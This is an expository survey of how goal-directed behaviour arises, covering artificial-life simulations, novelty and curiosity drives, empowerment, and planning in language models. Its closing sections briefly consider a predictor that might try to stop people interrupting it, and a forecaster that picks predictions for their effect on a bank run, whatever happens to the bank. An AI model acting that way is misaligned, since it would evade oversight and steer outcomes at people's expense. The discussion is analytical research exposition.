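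Lenia's patterns fit some theories of agency better than others. They maintain themselves, so they slightly resemble the living things in self-maintenance theories, although they don't have to find energy to keep going. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) tested four patterns by blocking some of the information available to them, and explained their behaviour using the mathematics of dynamical systems. This kind of explanation doesn't by itself rule out a goal, since physics presumably explains a fox's behaviour too. But a pattern that regains its shape after being disturbed may be no more goal-directed than a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Even the hardiest patterns could be said to pursue only a few things, such as staying in one piece and continuing to move.

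### Creatures that look for food

In other worlds, neural networks control creatures that have to eat. One of the first was PolyWorld, which Yaeger (1993) presented as an attempt to develop life in a computer. Its creatures can see, and they can learn because connections in their brains change as they live. According to Kenyon College's *Some other evo models*, their brains control moving, turning, eating, mating, attacking and showing a light. Creatures that gather enough food and find mates leave offspring, and the others die out.

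Yaeger's page *Polyworld Movies* shows a world with a large patch of food and a small one. The creatures soon evolved to stay near the large patch, and over time to use the small one too. Their brains also became more complex by a measure based on information theory. In a few other simulations, Yaeger used that measure as a fitness score, so any rise in complexity there doesn't show what happens without one.

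Later worlds are much larger. The experiments in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) ran for a million steps without resetting the creatures or their surroundings. The creatures could reproduce as long as they kept their energy within a certain range, and died if it fell too low. This works like the minimum requirement for survival in biological evolution.

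In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) gave their creatures memory and the ability to exchange messages, make the land more fertile, and program robots. The robots use no energy and take several turns for each turn the creatures take. The simulation supplies the robots, so evolution only had to find some use for them. Lu and colleagues proved that a suitable arrangement of robots could carry out any computation, though they had to design this arrangement by hand.

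In a run with 128 creatures and 32 robots, the creatures began travelling along diagonal stripes of land where they and the robots had increased the food supply. Lu and colleagues describe this as simple agriculture and tool use. Later the stripes collapsed and energy use fell. With 256 creatures, energy use repeatedly peaked and then dropped sharply because the creatures exhausted their main source of food.

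The evidence for communication is weaker. The creatures' actions became more sensitive to messages over time, which shows that messages had an effect but not that they contained useful information. With 256 creatures, this sensitivity stayed close to zero. Lu and colleagues also found that results varied widely with the starting conditions, so the farming may not be typical.

The largest of these worlds had more than 60,000 creatures on a grid of over a million cells (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025, *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*). The creatures received no reward and no training during their lives. Each needed water, energy and "biomass", the material from which it made offspring. A network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters controlled each creature's actions, and a child inherited its parent's network with small random changes.

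In one experiment, the creatures lived by a beach between water and land. Many wandered inland, couldn't find their way back to water and died, leaving their biomass on land. As it built up there, less remained in the water to support new creatures. In a typical run with creatures that couldn't sense direction, the population died out after about 185,000 steps.

Creatures with a built-in compass did much better. After about 150,000 steps in a similar run, some began to collect biomass from the land and return to the water. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population remained stable until the run ended at 2 million steps. This behaviour evolved in all four runs with compasses on grids of at least 256 × 256 cells. In smaller worlds, it evolved less reliably and populations died out more often.

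Bejjani and colleagues also gave some creatures a view of the 7 × 7 cells around them. These creatures moved less and ate more than blind ones, and their populations were larger and steadier. They attacked fairly rarely, but about 75% of their attacks killed. This suggests that they used sight to choose targets, although blind creatures sometimes had high kill rates too when they crowded together. The sighted creatures may not have been hunting for food, since killing a neighbour also removes a competitor.

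### From foraging to general agency

The journeys inland are the best evidence from these worlds that selection without a score can produce something like goal-seeking. A creature leaves the water, gathers biomass and returns before its own supply of water runs out, and its ancestors survived because they did the same. But the creatures have no memory, so each action depends only on what they sense at that moment. They can sense how much water they have left, and a rule such as "when water is low, walk west" might be enough to get them back.

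Results from other landscapes also suggest this. Creatures with compasses evolved to collect biomass from land in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, but in only two of four around a lake and three of four along a channel. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that this is because a creature on the island or isthmus can always reach water by walking straight east or west, while no rule that simple works around the lake or along the channel. If the creatures were seeking water more flexibly, the shape of the landscape should matter less. A direct test would be to reverse the beach, so that the water lay in the opposite direction, and see whether any creature from the original beach could still get back to water.

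Showing generality would require a further test. Bejjani and colleagues evolved a separate population in each landscape, so their results show that populations can adapt to one place over many generations, but not that an individual creature can cope with a new place during its life. That ability is more plausible in PolyWorld, whose creatures can learn, and in JaxLife, whose creatures have memory, but the behaviour reported there is mostly finding and producing food.

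These worlds also supply much of what an agent needs. In JaxLife and the beach world, the designers provided the creatures' bodies, senses, possible actions and method of reproduction, and evolution changed only the network connecting senses to actions. In the random soups, reproduction had to evolve, but without an added score these soups have produced little besides better copying. No world described here has gone from random code to a creature that looks for food.

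Evolution without a score may still be able to go further. The largest runs in the beach world took about ten hours on one graphics processor, which is very little compared with the billions of years that life has evolved across the Earth. Bejjani and colleagues think larger and richer worlds could lead to increasingly intelligent agents. So far, larger worlds have mainly made foraging appear more reliably and populations survive longer. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that even larger worlds would produce new abilities.

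Which abilities a world rewards may matter more than its size. EQU evolved in Avida only when simpler operations also brought a benefit, and solutions to easy polynomials helped programs solve harder ones. In a world without a score, the food, landscape and other creatures have to provide these intermediate benefits. A mind that could pursue many different goals would bring little benefit to creatures on a beach where they need only walk inland and back.

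## Do novelty, curiosity and survival drives remove the objective or replace it?

In artificial worlds, evolution without a score has so far produced little more than foraging. Other methods keep a score that doesn't measure performance on a task. Researchers reward programs for doing something new, meeting surprises, keeping their options open or staying alive, and hope that useful abilities will follow. Each method still has a process that raises or lowers a number, and in nearly every case a person decided what that number would measure, though some researchers describe such methods as searching without objectives.

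### Searching for novelty

A score that measures progress can mislead a search. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a finger trap, a tube that grips harder when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person must first push their fingers further in, so a score based on how close the fingers are to being free would penalise the first correct move.

Novelty search ignores progress. It scores each candidate by how far its behaviour lies from the most similar behaviours so far:

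novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*,

where *d*₁ to *d*ₖ are the distances to the *k* nearest behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. If *k* is 3 and the distances are 2, 3 and 4, the score is 3. The program breeds from the highest-scoring candidates and adds a behaviour to the archive if its score exceeds a threshold. A new behaviour scores poorly once there are others like it, so the population has to keep spreading out.

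Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. One method selected robots for novelty, judged only by where they ended up. Another used the same evolutionary algorithm but rewarded robots for ending close to the goal, which drew them into dead ends beside it. A third selected robots at random.

| Method | Hard maze solved | Same maze with two walls removed |
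|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 39 of 40 runs | 5 of 100 runs |
| Closeness to the goal | 3 of 40 runs | 2 of 100 runs |
| Random selection | 4 of 40 runs | Not tested |

The second column shows how much novelty search depended on the maze being enclosed. In a closed maze, robots soon run out of new places near the start and can reach others only by learning to get around obstacles. With two walls missing, a robot can wander into empty space and end up somewhere new every time without learning anything about mazes.

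The measure of difference also matters. When Lehman and Stanley described each behaviour only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the closed maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because it treated robots in opposite corners as the same if they were equally far from the goal. *Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes that what novelty search explores depends on the beliefs of the person who sets it up. In the maze, that person had good reason to think final position mattered.

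Novelty search also worked outside mazes, when Lehman and Stanley used it to evolve controllers for a two-legged robot. Those controllers walked the robot 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for controllers selected for distance. Early in evolution every robot falls over, and selecting for distance favours whichever falls furthest. Novelty search soon runs out of new ways to fall, and staying upright is then one of the few behaviours that still count as new.

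### Growing problems and solutions together

Novelty search explores a fixed world, but in *minimal criterion coevolution*, an algorithm by Brant and Stanley, the world changes too. The algorithm evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of programs that try to solve them. A maze may reproduce if at least one program solves it, and a program may reproduce if it solves at least one maze. Some researchers see a similar pass mark in natural selection. The mazes grew more complex and the programs kept up, although nothing ranked them. But *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) points out that programs are under no pressure to get better at a maze after solving it, and that the algorithm throws away any maze that is slightly too hard for the current programs.

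POET adds that pressure. It starts with flat ground and an untrained neural network that controls a two-legged walker, then repeats three steps:

1. It makes new obstacle courses by randomly altering the gaps, stumps, stairs or roughness of courses whose walkers already do well. It keeps a new course only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 points on it, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial, and gives priority to courses unlike earlier ones.
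2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better.

Wang and colleagues took three difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers from scratch on each, five times per course. A course counted as solved at 230 points, but the best scores from this training were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Those walkers had learned to stop in front of the first big obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still. POET's walkers got past such obstacles with skills they had learned on easier or different courses.

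Each walker nevertheless had an ordinary task objective. It earned points for moving forward and lost points for tilting, using its motors and falling. Only the choice of courses was open-ended, and it was limited to five adjustable features with fixed maximum values. Wang and colleagues argue that a truly open-ended process would eventually have to change the reward function as well. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which describes a later version of the algorithm, acknowledges that the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

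### Rewarding surprise

Novelty search and POET compare many candidates with one another. *Curiosity* gives a single learner a reason to explore. In its simplest form, the learner predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its mistake:

reward = (predicted observation − actual observation)²,

summed over everything it observes. A second part of the system trains the predictor to make this error smaller, while the learner looks for situations that make it larger. Familiar places become dull as the predictor improves, and the learner moves on.

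This fails when something stays unpredictable. Suppose a screen shows 100 dots, each of which turns black (0) or white (1) at random at every step. The best prediction for each dot is 0.5, so the error stays at 0.25 per dot, or 25 in total. A door that opens when the learner pushes it may be very surprising at first, but its reward soon falls to zero, so the learner will end up watching the screen.

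Gershman describes two attempts to solve this problem. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and co-workers rewarded *learning progress*, the expected fall in the error. The error for the screen stays at 25, so watching it earns no reward. Deepak Pathak and co-workers trained their system to predict actions instead of raw observations, which makes it easier to ignore whatever the learner's actions don't affect. That should help with a screen across the room, but less if the learner is holding a remote control that changes the picture at random.

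An agent rewarded for prediction errors of any kind is also drawn to bad surprises as much as good ones. Gershman notes that it may spend a lot of time in states it would do better to avoid.

### Keeping options open

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a drive called *empowerment*, which measures how much influence an agent has over what it will observe later. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry to its later observations:

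empowerment in state *s* = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*).

Here *A* is the action, *S*′ is what the agent observes afterwards, and *I* is *mutual information*, the number of bits that the observation reveals about the action. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, *p*(*a*). If each action always has the same result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce.

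A robot on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. In an open cell, its five actions lead to five different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit walls and leave the robot in place, as staying does, so only three outcomes are possible and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore leave the corner, although nobody gave it a destination. Looking two steps ahead widens the gap, because the robot can reach 13 cells from the open cell but only 6 from the corner, which gives 3.70 and 2.58 bits.

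Random noise doesn't attract this robot. On a floor so slippery that every action sends it to a random neighbouring cell, its choice of action has no effect on where it lands, so empowerment is zero. But empowerment can still fail to guide the robot. In a large empty room, one-step empowerment is the same in every cell away from the walls, so the robot has no reason to prefer any of them. Looking further ahead helps, but with five actions there are already almost ten million possible ten-step sequences. Empowerment also rewards the robot for having options but gives it no reason to use them.

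### Staying alive

Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, object that in many of these methods researchers build in a motive, such as "novelty is good". They would start instead from what they consider the most basic goal of life, avoiding death. For an animal, this means *homeostasis*, keeping internal conditions such as energy and temperature within a certain range.

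Homeostatic reinforcement learning, a framework from computational neuroscience, turns this into a reward. A simple version is

reward = distance from the healthy state before acting − distance afterwards.

Suppose an agent's healthy energy level is 100. If its level is 60 and it eats 30 units of food, its distance from the healthy level falls from 40 to 10, which earns a reward of 30. If it eats the same food when its level is 100, it overshoots by 30 and receives −30. Food is therefore valuable only to a hungry agent, and the designer doesn't need a separate rule for when to eat or stop. With several internal variables, the agent has to decide which need is most urgent.

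Horibe and Yoshida cite studies, including some of Yoshida's own, in which agents trained on homeostatic reward developed various goal-directed behaviours. They suggest giving such an agent a network with memory. The agent might then develop curiosity and an internal model of its surroundings because both would help it survive, even though neither is rewarded directly. This is plausible, since an agent that explores while it is well fed will know where to look when food is scarce. However, their paper is a short proposal and reports no experiment.

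*Active inference*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, combines survival and curiosity in a single quantity. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*:

expected free energy = −E[ln *P*(*o*)] − expected information gain.

*P*(*o*) is a probability that the agent's model assigns to each observation *o*, and it works as a preference. Observations that go with a healthy body have high probability, so the first term is small if the plan leads to them. The second term favours plans that will help the agent learn about the world.

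Suppose a mouse's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. Food is in one of two boxes, but the mouse doesn't know which. Nearby is a machine that releases food at random half the time. Either option has a 50% chance of feeding the mouse, so the first term of the expected free energy is 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.20 for both. Opening a box also tells the mouse where the food is, which lowers the expected free energy by ln 2, or 0.69. The mouse learns nothing from using the machine. The expected free energy is therefore 0.51 for the box and 1.20 for the machine, so the mouse opens a box. Unlike an agent driven by simple curiosity, an agent with this drive can distinguish uncertainty it can reduce from random noise.

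Both survival drives define the desired outcome more precisely than novelty or empowerment does, since someone has to specify the healthy energy level or the preferred observations. In animals, natural selection supplied them. These drives can also be satisfied too easily. Under either formula, an agent with a full store of food and nothing left to learn would have no reason to ever leave a safe corner.

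### A reward that nobody wrote

A program can also have an objective without containing a reward. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that receives one goal state, such as a location in a maze, but no rewards, examples or intermediate goals. The learner explores effectively long before it first reaches the goal, even though it has no built-in drive to explore.

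The learner has two parts. The *critic* represents every state as a vector, a list of numbers, and training makes the vector for a state and action similar to those of the states that tend to follow. The *actor* chooses actions whose vectors are similar to the goal's. Bastankhah and colleagues proved that, if training aligns the vectors as intended, the actor is in effect maximising

*ψ*(*s*₀)·*ψ*(*g*) + *γψ*(*s*₁)·*ψ*(*g*) + *γ*²*ψ*(*s*₂)·*ψ*(*g*) + …,

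where *ψ*(*s*ₜ) is the vector for the state at step *t* and *ψ*(*g*) is the vector for the goal. This has exactly the form of a discounted total reward. The "reward" in each state is its similarity to the goal, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

This hidden reward explains the exploration. At the start, all states look much like the goal. The critic then has to tell the visited states apart, and the features they all share with the goal don't help, so their similarity to the goal falls towards zero. The actor then heads for places it hasn't tried. After the actor finds the goal, the states along the successful path become more similar to the goal, and the actor follows that path again.

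As with the twitching device, one can always invent a function that some behaviour maximises, so Bastankhah and colleagues tested theirs by intervening. In a maze of four rooms, they gave a patch in one room the same vector as the goal. The agent was strongly drawn to the patch, and often detoured through it even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, the agent avoided the room and found another way round. The hidden reward therefore predicted behaviour in situations that had not been used to derive it.

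They also found that the exploration didn't depend on neural networks. A simple table with one vector for each state explored well too. But when they replaced the vectors with a separate similarity score for every pair of states, the learner needed about 100 times as much experience. Short vectors force the states to share a limited number of dimensions, which seems to be why the exploration is efficient.

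This learner always had objectives, since the researchers chose its goal and the critic had an explicit loss, but nobody chose the reward that guided its exploration. The study covers only goal-reaching tasks, but it shows that the absence of a reward from a program's code is poor evidence that the program isn't maximising one.

### An agent that chooses its own goals

Gershman proposes moving the choice of objective into the agent. At any moment the agent has a goal state *g*, and its reward is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. A *subjective function* decides which goal it should pursue, based on the agent's own condition. Gershman's main candidate is the expected discounted sum of *prediction errors*, the differences between how well things go and how well the agent expected them to go. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

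attraction of goal *g* = *V* − *V̂*,

where *V* is the value the agent would really obtain by pursuing *g*, and *V̂* is its own estimate of that value.

Suppose an agent could obtain a value of 0.6 by trying to climb a wall but estimates only 0.2. The attraction is the difference, 0.4. As the agent practises, its estimate rises to 0.6, the attraction falls to zero and it moves on. A goal far beyond its abilities has no attraction either, provided the agent knows it is out of reach. The agent also can't create lasting attraction by treating everything as rewarding, because its estimates would catch up and the difference would disappear.

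Gershman connects this with human behavior. In one experiment, researchers asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall, and most took one within easy reach. Children invited to play instead tended to choose the pencils they had to jump for. Jumping is an inefficient way to collect pencils, but it may help children learn how high they can jump.

The proposal is not yet a working algorithm, and one difficulty is that the agent doesn't know *V*. It has to predict which goals will turn out better than it expects. But if it can predict that, it has a reason to raise its estimate at once, which removes the surprise before it acts. Gershman assumes that the estimate stays fixed, or changes slowly, while the agent chooses. Future experiments will have to test whether this works with a very large number of possible goals.

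The proposal also has an objective. Gershman calls a subjective function a "higher-order objective function" and notes that the two levels can always be merged by treating the agent's internal state as part of the environment. The agent then has a single fixed objective, and its changing goals are steps towards it.

### An objective without a destination

Supporters of open-ended search reply by defining "objective" narrowly. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, argue that an objective in evolutionary computing is usually a particular point, or set of points, that the search is meant to reach. Neither natural evolution nor novelty search has such a target. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, similarly don't count general improvement, such as increasing reward, as a goal in the narrow sense, because it specifies no value at which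 the agent would be finished.

Novelty search differs from ordinary optimisation because the same behaviour can score high today and low next week, so there is no fixed peak to climb. But it still has an objective, even though that objective keeps changing. *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022) describes the argument that a continually changing objective distinguishes open-ended search from optimisation, but does not accept it. Elvis Presley and his band hadn't planned the new sound they stumbled on in the studio, but they were trying to record a good song. On this view, creative people do have objectives, though very general ones.

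Novelty can serve as an ordinary objective function. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) looks for simulated worlds that never stop changing. A large model trained on images and text compares each picture of a world with all earlier ones and records its similarity to the closest match. The search then minimises the average of these similarities. The model stands in for a human observer, so what counts as new depends on what it learned to distinguish.

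The best evidence for Lehman and Stanley's position comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked and passing them on to others. Users produced recognisable faces, cars and butterflies, usually from pictures that looked nothing like them. When Woolley and Stanley later made such pictures the explicit target of an automatic search with the same encoding, the search couldn't reproduce them effectively. A fixed target was therefore a worse guide than many people's changing tastes. But those people had goals of their own, so Picbreeder does not show that a process can work without any goals.

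Novelty, curiosity and survival drives all replace the task objective with another one, unless an objective has to be a specific end state. They also leave important choices to a person.

| Drive | What a person still chooses |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Which differences between behaviours count |
| Curiosity | What the agent has to predict |
| Empowerment | How far ahead to look, and which observations count |
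| Homeostatic reward | Which internal conditions matter, and their healthy levels |
| Active inference | Which observations the agent prefers |
| Expected prediction error | Which goals are possible, and how the agent learns their value |

People may also decide afterwards which results are worth keeping. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) argues that several recent multi-agent systems with no single fixed task are not free of goals, because an external standard of success selects among the behaviours that emerge.

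A learner can develop specific goals from a reward that specifies no task. Rolf and Asada rewarded a simulated learner for *visual saliency*, roughly how much something stands out in its field of view. Without being told to reach for anything, it came to treat objects as things to reach for, learned to identify its own hand, and used the two together to guide its reaching. But its learning method was designed to find goals in rewards, by explaining each reward as the distance between a desired result and an actual one. Rolf and Asada proved that any reward function can be rewritten this way, so finding such a goal doesn't by itself reveal anything about the learner. The learner's later use of the goal is stronger evidence.

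## Does training on prediction alone produce an agent?

Novelty, curiosity and survival drives all score a system by the results of its actions. A base model takes no actions during training and only learns to predict existing text. It can still write a scheming villain and, with suitable software around it, repair faulty programs. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the model an agent or only something that can imitate agents.

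### The next-word loss

For a text of *n* words, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the loss is

*L*(*θ*) = −ln *p*(*x*₁) − ln *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) − … − ln *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁),

where each *p* is the network's probability for the real next word, given the words before it.

Suppose the text is "She ordered tea and left". After "She ordered", the network gives "coffee" a probability of 60% and "tea" 20%. Training makes "tea" slightly more probable in this position. The network then predicts what follows "She ordered tea", and would do so even if it had given "coffee" a probability of 100%. Engineers call this *teacher forcing*, because the real text always replaces the network's guess.

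Under teacher forcing, the network sees the real text next, whatever it predicted. A story in which everybody falls asleep would be easy to continue, but if the characters in the real text stay awake, predicting sleep raises the loss at that word and leaves the rest of the story as hard to predict as before. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) makes the related point that this training teaches a model how text continues without directly teaching it what will happen after an action. The model can still learn about consequences indirectly, because people often write about them. But an agent chooses actions for their effects, and during this training the model's outputs have no effects to reward.

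### Preparing for later words

A language model's output predicts only the next word, but its internal computation can also help predict later words. Most language models are *transformers*, which can use numbers they computed at earlier words. Training can therefore adjust what the model computes at the fifth word so that it predicts the ninth word better.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separated the two influences by imagining that each position *i* in the text has its own copy of the parameters, *θ*ᵢ. If *ℓ*ⱼ is the loss at position *j*, the gradient is the sum of

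∂*ℓ*ⱼ / ∂*θ*ᵢ over all positions *i* and all *j* ≥ *i*.

The terms with *j* = *i* improve the network's current prediction, while those with *j* > *i* improve later predictions and may make the current one worse. Wu and colleagues call this second effect *pre-caching*. Their alternative explanation is *breadcrumbs*, where whatever helps predict the next word also happens to help predict later ones. To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" networks without the *j* > *i* terms.

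The first test was an artificial task that called for preparation. At each step the network usually had to repeat the current number, but sometimes it had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. This is much easier if the network computes the function for each number as it arrives. Ordinary networks did so, even when they needed the sum only 1% of the time. Their error was below 0.1, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.26. The myopic networks' errors were between 0.97 and 1.26.

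Pre-caching mattered much less on real text. A network with the design of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the ordinary network typically gave the right word about 13% more probability. A network that could see only the current word had a loss of 5.33, so myopic training kept most of the benefit of seeing earlier text. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had already gone through ordinary training before the comparison, so part of the gap may come from switching training methods.

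A model can pre-cache information that will help it predict later text without steering that text, just as an interpreter can write down a name the speaker will probably use again without changing what the speaker says.

### Predicting a planner

Much of what people write, such as records of chess games, proofs and computer programs, results from planning. A network can predict some of it from memory or from surface patterns. But to predict a strong player's move in a position that has never occurred, it may have to work out which moves are good. Training on prediction can therefore reward planning, because planning helps the network guess what a planner will do.

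The word "an" can serve as a small test of whether a language model plans ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" only because "accountant" follows it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call this planning only if the model has an internal representation of the later word that causes it to write both that word and words that lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes what a probe can find in a model from what shapes its output.

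Hanna and Ameisen studied how the openly available Qwen-3 language models choose between "a" and "an". The smallest model always wrote "a", while the one with 14 billion parameters was right on more than 80% of the examples that needed "an". In the larger model, they found features for words such as "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article. Switching these features off made the correct "an" less likely. In models that had got "an" wrong, making the features five times stronger made "an" more likely.

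When the same models wrote rhyming couplets, they represented the sound they needed but hardly planned the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the first line's rhyme with those for a different sound, and the larger models then ended the second line with the new sound about 40% of the time. But the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

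Hanna and Ameisen think teacher forcing may be one reason models don't plan more. If a model fails to plan for "accountant" and guesses "a", training supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its mistake. They expect models trained on their own output to face more pressure to plan.

The Qwen-3 models in these experiments had been further trained on instructions. The base versions, which had not, were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an" but worse at a similar task that involved arithmetic. For the base models, Hanna and Ameisen checked only the answers, not the internal computations.

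Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked inside a base model in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They compared two versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on simple programming problems. To test for planning, they suppressed an internal feature that pointed to a later word. They counted the feature as part of a plan if suppressing it removed the later word and changed both the next word and some of the words in between.

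The researchers started from 60 problems that the instruction-trained version had solved. It had clearly planned in 13 of them and clearly improvised in 11, writing each word without preparing for a later one. The base model solved all 11 problems where the instruction-trained version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 where it had planned. One of the problems needed the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. The base model had features that pointed towards the "2" in this formula, and others that pointed towards a minus sign in an incorrect formula. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct formula.

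Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training refines planning that already exists in the base model. Their comparison of the two versions exaggerates the benefit of that training, because they chose only problems that the instruction-trained version could solve, but this doesn't affect the finding that the base model plans at all. Both studies used small models, and since planning increased with size, today's much larger models probably plan further ahead.

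None of this planning shows that a base model has a goal. To test for a goal, we have to specify an outcome beyond the system's own behavior, and the words a model writes are its behavior. The ability to prepare for a later word could be useful to an agent, but it could also be useful to a very good predictor that has no goals.

### Characters with goals

The *simulator view*, which dates from 2022, explains how goal-directed text could come from a model with no goals. It compares the model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a fox chasing a rabbit and the rabbit running away, but the laws don't have either animal's goal. A language model can similarly write both sides of a negotiation, or a hero and a villain trying to ruin each other. On this view, the model is a *simulator*, and the characters, which may or may not have goals, are *simulacra*.

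The characters last only as long as the text supports them. A prompt about a smuggler may produce a character who plans a route, tries to bribe a guard and changes the plan when the guard refuses. If the next chapter is about the weather, the smuggler disappears, and the model does nothing to keep him in the story. Better prediction doesn't necessarily produce more capable characters. When the text records a beginner's chess game, a better predictor more accurately predicts the beginner's mistakes.

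*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar account by Murray Shanahan and co-workers. In that account, the model simulates a mixture of all the characters that fit the text so far, weighted by how likely each one is, and each new word changes the weights.

An agent whose goal was to predict text well or to play its parts convincingly should try to make its text easier to predict when it has the chance, or try to stop people from interrupting it. Training never rewards either behaviour, because the network's outputs don't affect its inputs during training. This is a reason to doubt that the model has such a goal. Supporters of the simulator view also say they have seen no sign of one, though the models they had in mind were much weaker than current ones.

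The simulator view is mainly about where the goals are, and it leaves open how much a simulated agent could do. If someone connects the smuggler's lines to a real bank account, money moves whether the goal belongs to the model or the character. Richens and colleagues' definition of a general agent also takes the goal as an input, and a prompt can supply one. So a base model with a prompt and a way to act might count as an agent as long as the character lasts, even if the same model without a prompt does not.

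The view also assumes that training produces something close to a pure predictor. There is a separate dispute about whether training could instead produce a network that runs an internal search and has its own objective.

### Where simulated agents fall short

One can turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly having it predict what a successful agent would do next and carrying out that action. Douglas and colleagues show that this can fail even if the predictor is perfect.

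One problem is that a model trained only to predict may treat its own actions as evidence. Suppose a trader with inside information always buys before a price rises and sells before it falls. A model that sees the trades and profits, but not the information, correctly learns that prices rise after this trader buys and fall after this trader sells. When the model trades, it buys or sells at random and expects a profit either way. Douglas and colleagues call this an *auto-suggestive delusion*, a term from earlier research. A language model may similarly guess that a paper's author is called Maxwell, then read its own guess and become confident that Maxwell wrote the paper.

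The other problem is that the model may expect its own later actions to be bad. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next. A player who starts with a diamond wins only by choosing diamonds the other two times as well, but then always wins, so the best strategy is to choose diamonds throughout.

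Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Half start with a diamond, and a quarter of those win, which is 1/8 of all players. The other half start with a heart, and half of those win, which is 1/4 of all players. So only one in three winners started with a diamond. When asked to play as a winner would, the model therefore opens with a heart two times out of three. It favors hearts because most players who start with a diamond soon make a mistake, even though the model would not make that mistake when playing as a winner.

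Training the model on its own winning games improves its play, whereas more games from the original players wouldn't, because it already predicts those players accurately. When the model first plays as a winner, the odds that it opens with a diamond are 1 to 2. It wins every game it opens with a diamond and half of those it opens with a heart, so the odds double each time it trains on its own wins, to 1 to 1, then 2 to 1, and reach 256 to 1 after nine rounds. Douglas and colleagues proved that such a process approaches the best possible strategy in any game with a limited number of moves and situations and a single win-or-lose result at the end, provided the original players tried every move at least some of the time.

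The researchers also tested both problems on small transformers. The first experiment used a padlock with 15 switches, some of which had a different correct setting in every game. The model learned from experts who knew the code, so it predicted that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches. Training on its own games reduced the researchers' measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate only rose from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had no way to determine the code.

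In the second experiment, the model learned noughts and crosses from all 255,168 possible games. The researchers then asked it to play as a winner against an opponent who moved at random. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 0.71 when it went first. After two rounds of training on its own games, its score rose to 0.83. The mismatch between the model's predictions and its play did not fall steadily, but the theory guarantees this only in the long run.

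This retraining adds a task objective to prediction. The loss still measures prediction, but somebody has to record which games the model won and then ask it for a win. In the card game, training on all the model's games regardless of the result would only teach it to play as it already does.

### When predictions change the outcome

A predictor could also affect the world without anyone asking it to act. Suppose a bank's customers read a model's forecasts. If the model announces a probability *p* that there will be a run on the bank next week, the run happens with probability

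*q* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

A forecast of 0 leaves a 10% chance of a run, and a forecast of 1 raises it to 90%. The average loss is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which gives these results:

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

If engineers repeatedly retrain the model to match what happened, its forecast settles at 0.5. When the forecast is 0.9, runs happen 82% of the time, so retraining lowers it to 0.82. Runs then happen 75.6% of the time, and the forecast keeps falling toward 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 is the only one that matches how often runs happen, but it also has the highest average loss of any forecast from 0.04 to 0.96.

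A predictor that chose *p* for its effect would announce about 0.04. Runs would then happen 13% of the time, so the forecast would understate the danger, but the outcome would be easier to predict, which would more than make up for the error. Announcing 0.96 would work equally well, even though the bank would then almost certainly have a run, because such a predictor favors predictable outcomes regardless of what happens to the bank.

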